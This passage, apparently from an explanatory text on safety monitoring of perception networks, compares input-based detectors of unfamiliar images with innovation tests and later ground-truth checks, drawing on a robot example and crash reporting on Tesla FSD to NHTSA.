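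### Detectors that look at the inputs

An input-based detector checks whether an image resembles the training data. It needs no motion model and works on the first image, before a filter can absorb any error. It can detect fog even if the network's reported variance keeps the NIS normal, and it can flag an unusual image in which the network has detected nothing.

Whether a monitor catches a shift depends on the kind of shift. Ferreira and colleagues separate changes in image quality, such as snow or a faulty camera, from changes in content, such as a dog when the network has no category for dogs, or a truck lying on its side. Denoising or a backup sensor may help with a degraded image, but not when the objects look different from those in training. Deliberately manipulated inputs can also fool general-purpose monitors, so a system that may face them needs separate protection.

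The detector's main limitation is that inputs unlike the training data may be harmless, while inputs that resemble it may still lead to dangerous errors, as Ferreira and colleagues point out. They cite a top accuracy of about 91 percent on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, so even the best model misclassified about one in eleven familiar images. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would flag none of these errors. Ferreira and colleagues recommend judging monitors by how well they detect wrong predictions rather than unfamiliar inputs.

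Hodge and colleagues describe a related gap, in which a network's training settings may keep it from learning a particular traffic sign even though the training data covered that sign. The sign lies within the conditions the car's designers planned for, and a detector that only compares images with the training data has no basis for flagging it.

The detector also cannot catch errors that arise after the network. Hodge and colleagues mention a software module that calculates temperature in Celsius when the rest of the system uses Fahrenheit. If the robot's software similarly confused metres and feet, every camera image would still look ordinary. A slightly knocked lens could also go undetected, because the shifted view might look like any other view of the room.

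Input-based detectors and innovation tests therefore complement each other, and their combined results suggest different explanations:

| Input | Innovations | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Abnormal | The motion model is wrong, or the network errs on ordinary images |
| Unfamiliar | Abnormal | A shift is probably affecting the network's output |
| Unfamiliar | Normal | The change is harmless, or the filter or the reported variance hides the error |
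| Familiar | Normal | The system is healthy, or an ordinary-looking image hides a bias, a drift or a missed object |

The case in the third row is the hardest to act on. Stopping the robot for every unfamiliar image would make it useless in a changing building, but ignoring these images would give up the detector's main advantage. Slowing down and checking another sensor is a reasonable compromise. Handling the case in the fourth row requires evidence from outside the camera system.

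### Later checks against the truth

Sometimes the true value becomes available later, such as when the robot reaches its charging dock and its distance from the dock is known exactly. With the 3-metre bias, the estimate is off by more than four of its expected standard deviations, so one visit is usually enough to reveal the fault. Over many visits, the squared error divided by P⁺ would average 19 instead of 1, while the mean NIS would still be 1.

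The check comes too late to prevent an accident between dockings. A robot that docks once an hour takes 36,000 images between checks, and the slow drift reaches 3 metres in only 30. The dock is also a single, familiar place. A network that correctly measures the distance to it may still fail in a dark corridor, so engineers need true distances from varied places and conditions.

For systems on public roads, the ground truth often comes from records of crashes and near misses. Hodge and colleagues argue that a deployed system should log every violation of its safety requirements, because such violations can invalidate the argument that it is safe to operate. People must then find the relevant events among a very large number of recordings. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from uniformly identifying crashes that happened with FSD engaged. NHTSA believes this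 could have led to under-reporting for parts of the period, so the visibility warning may have failed in more than nine crashes.
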